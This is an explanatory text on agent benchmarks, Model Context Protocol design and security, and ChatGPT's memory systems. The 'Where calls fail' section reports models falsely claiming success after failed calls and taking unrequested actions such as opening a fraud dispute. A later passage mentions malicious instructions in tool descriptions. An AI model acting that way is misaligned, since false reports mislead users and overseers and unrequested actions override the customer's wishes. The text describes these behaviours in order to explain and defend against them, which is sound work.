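Later versions made the task harder. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), the customer also has to act, for example by changing settings on a phone. GPT-4.1 scored 34% on these telephone tasks and 74% on the shop tasks. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the shop, airline and telephone tasks. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* mentions corrections to faulty tasks, which may explain part of the rise in scores since 2024.

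Sierra's newest text-based test is set in a bank, and the model has to find the rules before it can apply them. The rules are spread over 698 documents, and an average task requires about 19 documents and between nine and ten function calls. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the tasks. Even with the right documents supplied, the best score was only about 40%, so most of the difficulty came after the search. By December the top score had doubled to 51.3%, with Qwen3.8 Max just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

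### The same task again

A shop needs a chatbot that handles the same request correctly every time. To measure this, Yao and colleagues ran each task n times, counted the c successes, and calculated the chance that k attempts picked from these would all be successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, its score for k attempts is C(6, k)/C(8, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The score is 6/8 = 75% for one attempt, 15/28 ≈ 54% for two and zero for eight. GPT-4o's score in the shop fell from 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight.

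If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of solving every task, its score for eight attempts would have fallen further, to 0.61⁸ ≈ 2%. So it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

Newer models are more consistent. According to Sierra, GPT-5.2's score on the bank tasks fell from 25.5% for one attempt to 9.3% for four, while GPT-5.5's fell from 37.4% to 20.6%. GPT-5.5 thus kept more than half of its score, compared with little more than a third for GPT-5.2.

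Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at 507 tasks from five kinds of business, including a hotel-booking service and a car insurer. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Model | Success per attempt | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | Success per attempt on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
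| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

Claude Opus 5 scores only 9 points higher than Kimi-K3 on a single attempt, but it is fully reliable on almost three times as many tasks. Its failures are concentrated in about half of the tasks, which a company could identify by testing and assign to a person. Kimi-K3's failures are spread over more than four fifths of the tasks, so a company could safely give it only a few.

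Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, so trying again would help if there were a way to identify a successful attempt, as tests do for computer programs. But in customer service, the first attempt may already have changed the database.

A model can also score well below its average in one kind of business. The older Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69% of the shop tasks but 8% of the insurance tasks. The simulated customers were cooperative and never changed their minds, so real customers may be harder to serve.

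### Where calls fail

Errors in a tool call can occur before the call, in the call itself or after the result has come back.

| Error | In Ana's case | What the host application can do |
|---|---|---|
| No call when one was needed | The model writes that parcels usually take three days | Require a call for questions about orders |
| Wrong function | It cancels the order instead of looking it up | Ask Ana before any change |
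| Invented argument | It fills in W1234 before she has given a number | Check that the order exists and is hers |
| Misread result | It gives the dispatch date as the delivery date | Return few fields, with clear names |
| False report of success | It tells her the refund is on its way after the refund function failed | Show the refund's status straight from the database |

OpenAI's interface has a setting that requires the model to call a function. This prevents the first error but makes the third more likely, because the model must then make a call even if it lacks the order number. Developers should use the setting only where the application already has the values the function needs.

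Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop. In 55% of them, the model had chosen a wrong argument or given the customer wrong or incomplete information. One customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with a mains adapter, and the model failed to choose the only suitable one in stock. In another 25%, the model made a wrong decision. For example, the shop allows one exchange per order, so a model that exchanged the first of two items straight away could not then exchange the second. In the remaining 19%, the model did only part of what the customer wanted, such as correcting the address on one order instead of all of them.

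Better models invented values less often. GPT-4o made 0.46 calls per task with an ID number that didn't exist, compared with 2.08 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The database rejects such a call, so the model gets a chance to correct it, but a real ID that belongs to the wrong item causes no error message.

In the 2026 tests by Li and colleagues, an average of 80% of each model's failures involved a function that returned an error, an unmet condition or a lookup that found nothing. The model didn't recover, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had succeeded. In another 10%, the model completed a change, but it was wrong, and in some of these cases the model still reported success. In only 3%, the model had the information it needed but never made the change. A program sorted the failures by their most visible sign, which may not be the original cause, and the largest group is very broad.

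Models can also do too much. Sierra found that many carried out the right actions and then added others without permission. In one example, a customer needed a new bank card, and the model also opened a fraud dispute that nobody had asked for. Each call in such a conversation can be valid, so a test that checks each call separately would miss the problem.

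## The Model Context Protocol: a shared standard for connecting tools

Ana's order lookup works only in the shop's own chatbot, because the shop's developers wrote both the function and the application that runs it. If she wants to ask Claude or ChatGPT about her parcel, somebody has to connect those products to the shop's software too. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for such connections. It specifies the messages that an AI application and an outside service send each other, so a service that supports MCP can work with any application that also supports it.

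Without a standard, N applications and M services need up to N × M separate connectors, so 10 applications and 50 services could need 500. With a standard, each application and each service implements it once, for a total of N + M implementations, or 60 in this example. The developer site TechStackups compares MCP to the Language Server Protocol, which did the same for code editors and programming languages.

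How much work MCP saves depends on how many applications and services need connecting. Connecting one application to one service takes a single connector without the standard and two implementations with it. A shop that only wants a chatbot on its own website is probably better off with plain function calling. TechStackups also considers MCP a poor fit for developers who call tools from inside their own agent programs.

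### From Claude Desktop to a shared standard

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024, arguing that connected systems were hard to scale when every data source needed a custom connector. Willison's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) describes the first working version, in which the Claude Desktop app started small programs on the user's computer and exchanged messages with them. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025 and Google announced its support in April, according to the references in Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol*. In late 2025, Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Anyone can now propose a change, and core maintainers decide what goes into the specification.

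In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main software libraries, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives 400 million. Neither figure counts users, since automated systems download the same library repeatedly. Claude's directory lists over 950 servers, some of which can do more than look things up. PPC Land (2026), a news site about advertising, reports that Meta let Claude and ChatGPT make changes in its ad system through MCP from the first day, while Microsoft's advertising server only reads data.

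### Hosts, clients and servers

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* defines three participants. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, and has the same role as the host application in earlier examples. A server is a program that gives the host access to a service, and can run on the user's computer or on the service's machines. Inside the host, a separate client exchanges messages with each server.

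A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as get_order_status. Resources are data that the host can read, such as the shop's returns policy. Prompts are reusable templates, for instance for a complaint about a damaged parcel. (In MCP, the word means such a template, not the full text that a model receives.)

In the Model Context Protocol's design, only the host has the full conversation, and servers can't access one another's data, so the shop receives only what the host sends it. This protects Ana's other conversations only as long as the model keeps them out of its tool calls. If a tool has a free-text "message" field, the model could copy anything from the prompt into it.

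Suppose Ana has connected her assistant to the shop's server and asks where order W1047 is.

1. The client sends the server a tools/list request.
2. The server returns the name, description and input schema of each tool.
3. The host combines this list with those of its other servers and puts the definitions in the prompt.
4. The model reads Ana's question and outputs a call to get_order_status.
5. The host passes the call to the shop's client, which sends it on as a tools/call request.
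6. The server looks up the order and returns the result.
7. The host adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes its answer.

For the model, this is ordinary function calling, so any model that can do that can use MCP servers.

### The same call before and after July 2026

The revision of 28 July 2026 is the largest since the protocol's launch. Under the previous one, from November 2025, a client that reached a server over the web had to introduce itself first. It sent an initialize request that gave its name, its capabilities and the revision of the protocol it used. The server replied with a session ID, and the client confirmed that it was ready. Every later request had to repeat the ID, so the call for Ana's order looked like this:

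```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer 7Qd2...
Mcp-Session-Id: 4e81-b0c7
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_order_status",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "W1047"}}}
```

The new revision has no opening handshake and no session ID, so one request is enough:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer 7Qd2...
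MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_order_status
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_order_status",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "W1047"},
            "_meta": {
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
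              "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
                {"name": "ana-assistant", "version": "1.0"}}}}
```

The client now sends the protocol version and its capabilities, such as being able to ask the user a question on the server's behalf, with every request. Previously, the two sides exchanged this information once. The change makes the protocol stateless in the same sense as a language model, because each request contains everything the server needs to interpret it. The extra text goes only to the server, so it takes up no space in the model's prompt.

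### Load balancing, routing and caching

A busy service runs several copies of its server, and a load balancer distributes requests among them. Under the old revision, the copy that issued a session ID usually kept that session in its own memory. With three copies and random distribution, the next request would reach the right copy a third of the time, and the next five would all reach it about once in 243 attempts. Operators therefore had to send each client back to the same copy or give all the copies a shared store of sessions. Google had run into this problem when it deployed MCP servers on its cloud, and it helped design the change that now lets any copy answer any request.

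The new headers help with routing because a gateway, which handles traffic before it reaches the server, can read the method and the tool's name from them without parsing the JSON. The shop could use this to allow a thousand order lookups a minute but only ten refunds. The server must reject any request whose headers and body disagree, because otherwise a caller could label a refund as a lookup and get past the refund limit.

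The reply to tools/list now specifies how long the client may keep the list and whether different users may share it. If the limit is five minutes, an application that used to fetch the list before each of 60 questions in an hour only has to fetch it about 12 times. The shop should not let users share the list if it shows some tools only to staff.

Servers should also return their tools in a fixed order, which helps with prompt caching. An inconsistent order caused the bug that broke caching in Codex. A client that stores the tool list saves only network requests, since every prompt must still include the tool definitions.

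According to the Model Context Protocol list of changes, the revision also removed a client's ability to resume a response after the connection breaks, so the client has to send the request again under a new ID. Resending is harmless for an order lookup, but a refund tool needs an idempotency key to avoid paying out twice.

Servers used to rely on an open connection to ask the user something in the middle of a call. Now the server replies with a question and a piece of text, requestState, that records its progress. The client asks the user, then repeats the original call with the answer and the same text, so a different copy of the server can continue. The database company Supabase, whose server already ran without sessions, says it can now ask users to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it.

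This text passes through the client, which could change it. In an example from the Model Context Protocol maintainers, requestState contains a step number and the names of three files to delete. It is written in base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. A server that used the text without checking it could delete the wrong files, so the server should sign the text or check its contents again.

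### Where the data goes without sessions

Removing sessions from the protocol doesn't stop an application from storing data. Ana's orders are still in the shop's database, as they were before the revision. Only temporary information that belonged to a session, such as the contents of a shopping basket, has to be kept some other way.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends using handles, which are IDs that refer to data a server keeps between calls. When the model calls create_basket, the server stores an empty basket and returns an ID such as bsk_7c19. The model includes this ID as an ordinary argument whenever it calls add_item. The server keeps the basket's contents, and the protocol treats the ID like any other text.

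The maintainers say this works better than hidden sessions because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another, but they don't give measurements. It also introduces a new risk, that the model will copy the ID incorrectly. In the τ-bench tests, models sometimes called functions with IDs that did not exist. If the host shortens a long conversation and drops the ID, the model can no longer access the basket, even though the server still has it. A clear error message at least lets the model start a new one.

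Handles also need protection. Jones (2026), in *MCP Is Growing Up*, warns that one could become "a magic token with unlimited power". If the server opens Ana's basket for anyone who sends bsk_7c19, a stranger who sees or guesses the ID can open it. The server should check on every call that the basket belongs to the person making the request. A server without logins can't check this, so its handles should be long, random and valid for a limited time.

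### What it costs to change over

Old servers kept working after 28 July. According to Model Context Protocol's *Beta SDKs for the 2026-07-28 MCP Spec Release Candidate Are Here* (2026), a new client falls back to the handshake when it reaches an old server, and the new Python library can answer both old and new clients from one address. Developers can therefore update at different times, but the libraries have to support both revisions for a while.

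How much work the change takes depends on the server. The Agentic AI Foundation expects most servers that just look things up to need only modest updates. Servers that depend on sessions, an open browser or long-running jobs need a wider review. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, advises their developers to start by finding all code that relies on the handshake or the session ID. Gateways that route traffic by session ID also need new rules, as noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* points out.

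The maintainers also deprecated three features, which will keep working for at least a year. One of them, sampling, lets a server request text from the host's model. Servers that need a model should now call a provider directly. Jones supports narrowing the protocol this way but notes that such servers may become harder to move between providers.

### Whose permissions the server uses

The shop's chatbot took Ana's customer number from her login on the shop's website. When the request comes from another company's assistant, the shop has no such login. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) solves this with OAuth, the standard behind many "Log in with…" buttons.

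The client's first request has no token, so the server refuses it. The refusal specifies which permission the client needs, for example orders:read, and how to find the authorization server, which issues tokens. The host opens that server's login page in a browser, where Ana logs in and approves the request. The client then receives an access token and attaches it to every later request. The shop's server can then act for Ana, but only with the permissions she approved.

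Each token is valid for one MCP server. The client must name that server when it asks for the token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other. The server also must not pass on the tokens it receives. If the shop's server needs data from the delivery company, it has to get a separate token for that. Without these rules, a dishonest server could use the token Ana gave it to act as her somewhere else. The rules are not new in this revision. Gupta notes in *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* that tokens have had to be tied to one server since mid-2025.

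Permissions limit the token further. If the model calls a refund function and the token allows only orders:read, the server refuses the call and returns the name of the missing permission. The client can then ask Ana to grant it. The model can't get around this by changing the arguments, because the server's code does the check.

The 2026 revision adds a check on which server issued a login. An assistant may use many authorization servers, and a malicious one could trick it into handing over a login code issued by another. The assistant's client must now record which server it expects a reply from and discard any reply that names a different one.

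These rules have gaps. Authorization is optional in MCP, and local servers get their passwords and keys from the user's computer instead. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap from November adds that the whole process assumes a person with a browser. An agent that works overnight has nobody to click "approve", so existing servers often rely on keys that someone has pasted in, or on tokens that last a long time. A token also can't show what Ana wanted. If she has allowed refunds, the server will accept a refund she never asked for, which is why the host should still ask her before it sends the call. (Tool descriptions can themselves contain malicious instructions, a form of the attack behind EchoLeak.)

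### What happens with a hundred tools

MCP makes adding tools so easy that a host can end up with far more than the model can handle well. The Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote in August 2026 that a server with a hundred tools takes up prompt space before the user has asked anything, and that models tend to choose tools less well as the list grows. They don't say how much less well, but OpenAI also advises starting with fewer than 20 functions.

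At an assumed 300 tokens per definition, a hundred tools take 30,000 tokens. If a conversation queries the model 20 times, it processes 600,000 tokens of definitions. Prompt caching, at the rates used earlier, reduces the cost to that of

(1.25 + 19 × 0.1) × 30,000 = 94,500 ordinary tokens

So caching takes care of most of the cost, but the model still has to choose among a hundred tools.

That choice is hardest when tools resemble each other. The shop's server and the delivery company's server may both have a tool called "search". The specification recommends unique names only within a single server and advises hosts to resolve clashes between servers, for example by adding a prefix to each name. With the names shop_search and delivery_search, the host can send each call to the right server, but the model can still pick the wrong tool if both descriptions read "Searches for a parcel".

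Anthropic identifies large results as the other main problem. When the model copies a long document from one service to another, the text enters the prompt as the result of the first call, and the model has to write it all out again as an argument of the second. Some results contain the same data twice, once as plain text and once as structured data, because older clients can read only the text. Server developers can't tell which version a given host will show the model. The maintainers plan to settle this, and the next revision is due on 30 March 2027.

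### Searching for tools and calling them from code

One remedy is to let the model search for tools. Anthropic offers a search tool that gives Claude access to thousands of other tools without putting all their definitions in the prompt. With the same assumed sizes, the search tool and five definitions it finds would take 1,800 tokens instead of 30,000.

The model now depends on the search, with the same risk as in document retrieval. If the search misses the refund tool, the model may tell Ana that refunds aren't possible. Engineers at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, found other drawbacks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Each search adds a delay, so tools that an agent needs every time are better loaded at the start. The engineers had sorted their tools into categories, and agents had trouble choosing between overlapping categories. Their method also requires clients to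 notice when a server's list of tools changes, which not all clients do correctly.

Large results call for a different remedy, in which the model writes a short program that calls the tools. Suppose the business customer with 2,000 orders asks how many arrived late and what they were worth. Instead of reading all 300,000 tokens of orders, the model could write:

```python
orders = shop.list_orders(status="delivered")
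late = [o for o in orders if o["delivered"] > o["promised"]]
print(len(late), sum(o["total"] for o in late))
```

The host runs this in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for untrusted code, and only the two printed numbers go back to the model.

For one example task, Anthropic reported that this approach cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000, or almost 99%. Claude Code Best Practice's *Claude Advanced Tool Use Patterns*, a set of notes for developers, gives a saving of about 37% for the version built into Claude's API. Such a difference is to be expected, because the saving depends on how much of the data the model can do without. It is nearly total when a program counts late orders, but almost nothing when the program fetches a contract for the model to read.

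Calling tools from code also makes some errors harder to notice. If list_orders returns only 100 orders at a time, the program above will count the late orders among the first 100 and print a plausible number. A model that had received the list might have noticed that it was too short. Approvals get harder too, because a single program can make hundreds of calls. If the host asks Ana only whether to run the program, she has to read the code to find out whether it looks up orders or cancels them. The host should therefore ask her before each call that changes something.

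## ChatGPT's memory: storing information about a user

Function calls and MCP servers give a model access to records that somebody else keeps, such as Ana's orders. ChatGPT's memory feature stores what users say about themselves. OpenAI has used three designs for it since 2024.

### Saved memories, 2024

OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024 and launched it that April. The first design used function calling, with a tool called bio. When a user typed "Remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", the model wrote a call to bio containing a sentence such as "User is traveling to Singapore in July." The host application saved the sentence to a list in the user's account and returned the message "Model set context updated".

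OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) says the model could also pick up details without the user asking it to. In one example, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish and later gets a birthday card with a jellyfish on it.

At the start of a new chat, the application put the saved entries in the prompt. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use stored memories, writes the simplest version of this as

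prompt = [m₁, m₂, …, mₙ ‖ q]

where each m is a memory entry, q is the user's question and ‖ means that one text follows the other. An entry with Ana's name is enough for the model to answer "What is my name?" in a new chat.

Users could open the list in the settings, read every entry and delete the ones they didn't want. From September 2024, ChatGPT also displayed "Memory updated" when the list changed.

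The list left out a lot, and its entries went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the 2026 design, compares using the list to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

### Dreaming, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that it calls dreaming. It goes through a user's past chats and writes down information that may be useful later, so a fact can enter memory without a tool call in the chat where the user mentioned it. The saved list stayed in use, and users could turn each feature on or off separately in the settings. They could still read every saved entry, and they could ask ChatGPT what it had taken from their past chats. OpenAI advised them to use saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always take into account.

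In June 2026, OpenAI rebuilt dreaming to work without the saved list. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the new version writes a prose profile, divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can read a summary of it, correct it, add to it or mark a detail "Don't mention this again". OpenAI also cut the computation needed to serve free users by about four-fifths, making it practical to offer them the new system.

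| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a write | A request from the user, or the model's own choice during a chat | The same, plus background processing of past chats | Background processing, plus the user's corrections |
| Where the text is kept | A list, separate from the chats | The list, plus information drawn from past chats | A profile that the system keeps updating |
| How it reaches a later prompt | The application adds the saved entries | It adds the entries and information from past chats | It adds details that seem relevant to the question |
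| What the user can inspect | Every entry | Every saved entry | A summary, and some sources for each answer |

The last design gives the user a less complete view than the first. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says the summary may leave out details. A list called Sources can appear below an answer to show the past chats, files or emails that contributed to the answer, but this list may also be incomplete. Where the option is available, users can switch back to the older list of separate entries.

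The help page explains only in general terms how a detail gets into a prompt. ChatGPT looks for relevant context when doing so is likely to improve an answer, and doesn't search the user's history every time. A stored fact can therefore fail to reach the model, as in document retrieval.

### The Singapore trip

OpenAI illustrates the new system with a user planning a work trip to Singapore in July, with a few free days at the end. From earlier chats about travel, the memory already records that the user likes wildlife photography, hotels with strong air conditioning and quiet dinners.

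Two months before the trip, the user asks for help with an itinerary. Without memory, the model suggests a standard tour of Marina Bay, Chinatown and either a park or the beach. With the stored preferences in its prompt, it sets aside a day for the wildlife parks at Mandai, suggests restaurants that take reservations and warns the user to check the hotel's air conditioning.

After a user's trip, dreaming changes the memory "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". In OpenAI's example, a user who is back home asks for takeaway places that are still open. With the old memory, the model gives the time in Singapore, 5:19 on Sunday morning, and recommends a McDonald's there, while with an updated one it lists restaurants near the user's home in California.

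To make this change, the process needs today's date and has to separate facts that expire, such as the trip, from those that don't, such as the preference for air conditioning. The first entry also lacked a year, so if left unchanged, it could mislead the model again the following summer.

### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI tested its three designs on recall, preferences and questions whose right answers change over time. According to The Decoder, the recall score rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The preference score rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for time-sensitive questions rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

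In the recall test, the model has to use a fact about the user, for example by recommending equipment that fits a camera the user described earlier. The preferences test checks, among other things, whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones.

The gains are large, but OpenAI wrote the tests and describes them mainly through examples like these. If the later designs also ran on newer models, some of the improvement comes from the models. The 2026 system still fails a quarter of the time-sensitive questions. The tests also measure whether ChatGPT uses a memory correctly, so they can't detect when it brings up a memory where nobody wants it.

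### What ChatGPT saved about its users

The best outside evidence comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe. Each person had at least 100 conversations and donated data they had obtained under the GDPR.

These files include the messages between the model and its tools. Dash and colleagues searched for replies from the bio tool that contained "Model set context updated". They traced each reply back to the call that contained the memory's text, and to the user's message before that call. This produced 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people. The data therefore cover the saved memories of the first design, not what dreaming writes.

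To find out who had started each entry, they searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". Only 84 entries (4%) followed such a request, and the other 96% were attributed to ChatGPT. The 96% figure may be slightly too high, because the listed phrases are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages. Still, it doesn't fit well with OpenAI's later description of a system that relied on strong cues from the user.

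GPT-4o then classified 28% of the entries as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as names, and 7% as containing data from the law's special categories, which include health and religion. OpenAI had said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving such sensitive details unless the user asked. But 7% is about 140 entries, and users had asked ChatGPT to save only 84 entries of any kind. If both counts are right, ChatGPT saved at least 60 or so sensitive entries without a request.

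These counts are rough. Two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time.

GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of entries. One was about a user's fear of failure, particularly in major career decisions. Most were less intimate than one might expect, because the "psychological" label covers any desire, intention, emotion, belief or similar mental state. Of the psychological entries, 73% contained a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals.

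### How accurate the entries were

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users had said. This figure is an average overlap of words:

overlap = words of the entry that also appear in the user's history / all words of the entry

An overlap of 84% doesn't mean that 84% of the entries are true. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." The user may well like the band, but could also have been choosing music for someone else. The entry can still have an overlap of 100% if "user" and "likes" appear anywhere in the history, which includes earlier memory entries. When Dash and colleagues compared each entry only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%.

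Their other check is more informative. GPT-4o read each entry beside the user's history and judged how well the history supported it.

| Judgement | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported | 4% |

About one entry in eleven had little or no support. Some of these entries may be correct, because the user had uploaded a file, such as a CV, that GPT-4o didn't see. On a sample of 50 judgements, two researchers agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time.

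A wrong entry can do more harm than a wrong answer because it is added to later prompts as a fact about the user. The rise in overlap when earlier entries are included suggests that old entries influence new ones, so one bad guess could lead to others.

### Files, paging and fading

Anthropic offers developers a memory tool that stores text as files in a folder. Claude can use function calls to list, read, create, edit and delete these files. For Ana, the folder might contain one file about her diet and another about her travel plans. When she asks for a recipe, Claude can open the diet file without adding the travel file to the prompt.

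The developer can read and edit these files, and can keep old versions to see when a fact changed. Anthropic also has a background process called dreaming. Glasp, a company that makes software for saving notes from the web, says this process writes its conclusions to files that people can read, while ChatGPT's users see a summary. The disadvantage of files is that the model has to open the right one. If Ana's nut allergy is in a file about a restaurant visit, Claude may never read it when she asks for a recipe.

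MemGPT, a research system from 2023, was an early attempt to let a model manage its own memory. It borrowed a technique called paging, which operating systems use to move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large disk. In MemGPT, the prompt served as the fast memory and a database served as the disk. When the prompt was nearly full, the software warned the model, which could save important facts to the database with function calls. The software then removed older messages from the prompt, but the model could still search for them later. Context windows held only a few thousand tokens at the time, so even a single long chat needed paging. Compaction in Codex also frees space in the prompt, but paging keeps the original text available.

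MemoryBank, another early system, let memories fade. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how it strengthens entries that are important or often used and lets neglected ones decline. The rule comes from a psychological model of forgetting:

retention = exp(−t/S)

Here t is the time since the system last used the entry, and S is the entry's strength, which grows with each use. After one unit of time, retention falls to 37% if S = 1, but only to 82% if S = 5. This clears out old trips without anyone having to delete them, but time alone is a poor guide to what matters. Ana may mention her allergy once in three years, and the system should remember it longer than a restaurant she asked about five times last week.

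### LongMemEval: recalling facts from old chats

The best-known public test of user memory is *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Its 500 questions are about facts scattered through a long chat history. Some need facts from several chats, some depend on dates, and some are about a fact that has changed. Thirty are about something the user never mentioned, so the correct answer is "I don't know."

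Wu and colleagues made the facts hard to notice. For example, a simulated user asks about car insurance and mentions in passing that she bought a car last month. They mixed these chats with unrelated ones to create histories of about 115,000 tokens in the standard version and 1.5 million in the long one.

In August 2024, researchers tested ChatGPT's memory with 97 questions, each about a history of only three to six chats. They typed in the chats one by one, then asked the question in a new chat. ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, answered 57.7% correctly. GPT-4o answered 91.8% correctly when the whole history was in its prompt, so most of ChatGPT's errors came from its memory rather than the model. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the chats continued. Coze, a rival product, scored 33.0% and often failed to save facts that users mentioned indirectly.

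On the standard histories, GPT-4o scored 60.6% when the prompt contained all 115,000 tokens and 87.0% when it contained only the relevant chats.

Wu and colleagues then compared ways of storing the history. Reducing it to separate facts lost information and lowered the overall score, although it helped with questions that combined several chats. Storing each exchange in full and using the extracted facts only to find it worked better, raising accuracy by 5.4%. ChatGPT's list of saved memories used the weaker approach, because the prompt contained the extracted fact without the exchange it came from.

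### What a score of 95% means

Makers of memory software now report very high scores on LongMemEval. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% for its own system and 94.87% for Mastra, the next best. But *ZenBrain* (2026) notes that published scores are not directly comparable, because each system uses its own procedure.

The difference can be large. ZenBrain lists a published score of 93.4% for Mem0, a widely used memory system. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) ran several systems on the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Mem0 scored 59.4%, and the paper's own system, StateMem, scored 65.6%. The model scored 66.6% when given the whole history, slightly more than with any of the memory systems.

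Another much-quoted figure, 96.6% for a system called MemPalace, measures search results rather than answers. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) explains that a question counts as solved if at least one of the first five search results contains a chat with the answer. A question that needs facts from three chats can therefore count as solved when the search has found only one of them.

A memory system can be worth using even if it doesn't score higher than reading the full history, because it processes much less text. ZenBrain scored 47.7% with an average of 963 tokens per question. Reading the full history scored 52.2% but used 110 times as many tokens.

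LongMemEval also doesn't test whether a system has drawn a false conclusion about its user, as in the Nirvana example. As *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out, every correct answer in the test is a fact that somebody stated in the chat. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), the benchmark's successor, instead tests what agents retain from their work on websites, with histories of up to 115 million tokens.

### Facts that go out of date without notice

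Dreaming can mark a July trip as finished once July is over. A memory system has to infer other changes from what the user says. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later writes, "I broke my leg while playing basketball yesterday." The message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes for a while.

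They wrote 400 cases of this kind and hid them in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the new message concerned the same fact as the old one, for example where the user lives. In the other half, as with the broken leg, a change in one fact affected another. Each case came with three questions:

- A direct one asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A misleading one says that the user cycles every day and asks for a bicycle maintenance plan.
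- An everyday one asks for a commute plan for this week.

The best model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the whole history and answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. When the new message concerned the same fact, the model got 92% of the direct questions right but only 30% of the misleading ones. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7% overall. Newer models have since replaced both.

The five existing memory systems did worse, partly because they ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that scored 8.7% without them. The best of them, LightMem, scored 17.8%. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem's search retrieved the new fact for 77.5% of the direct and misleading questions. Even when it did, LightMem answered 99% of the misleading questions wrong.

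The error began when LightMem stored the new message. In 60.5% of cases it found the old entry and could have compared the two, but it marked only 3.3% of these entries for an update. The old and new entries therefore both stayed in the store, and in most cases the old one ranked first when a question came.

Chao and colleagues then built CUPMEM, a system that settles the conflict when it saves new information. When a new message arrives, CUPMEM looks for stored entries the message might affect, including those on related subjects, and marks each as current, outdated, replaced or uncertain. With the same small model, this raised the score from 8.7% to 68%, but most of the gain came from the direct and misleading questions. On everyday requests, CUPMEM scored 32% and 43% for the two kinds of change, below Gemini's 71% and 55%.

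A few of the cases may be too strict. In one, a user who lives in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot. The system is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, but a person might reasonably think the user is on holiday.

Other tests had similar results, however. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) used conversations that span weeks or months and found that models and memory systems often reused facts that were no longer valid. In *MemTrace* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash answered 52.3% of questions correctly early in a history and 32.6% near its end, when more old information could interfere with its answers.

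### Correct facts in the wrong place

A memory can be accurate and up to date but still unwelcome in some answers. If every prompt includes every entry, each entry can influence the answer, whatever the question is about. Ana's interest in marathon running is useful when she asks about shoes, but she won't want it mentioned when she asks for help writing a letter of condolence.

PersistBench tests two failures of this kind. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), the benchmark has 200 cases in which memories from an unrelated part of the user's life may affect the answer, and 200 in which a stored belief may lead the model to agree with the user instead of telling the truth. For instance, if a stored memory records that Ana distrusts antibiotics, the model might play down a treatment she needs. Another 100 cases contain a memory that the model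 should use, so a system can't score well by ignoring every memory.

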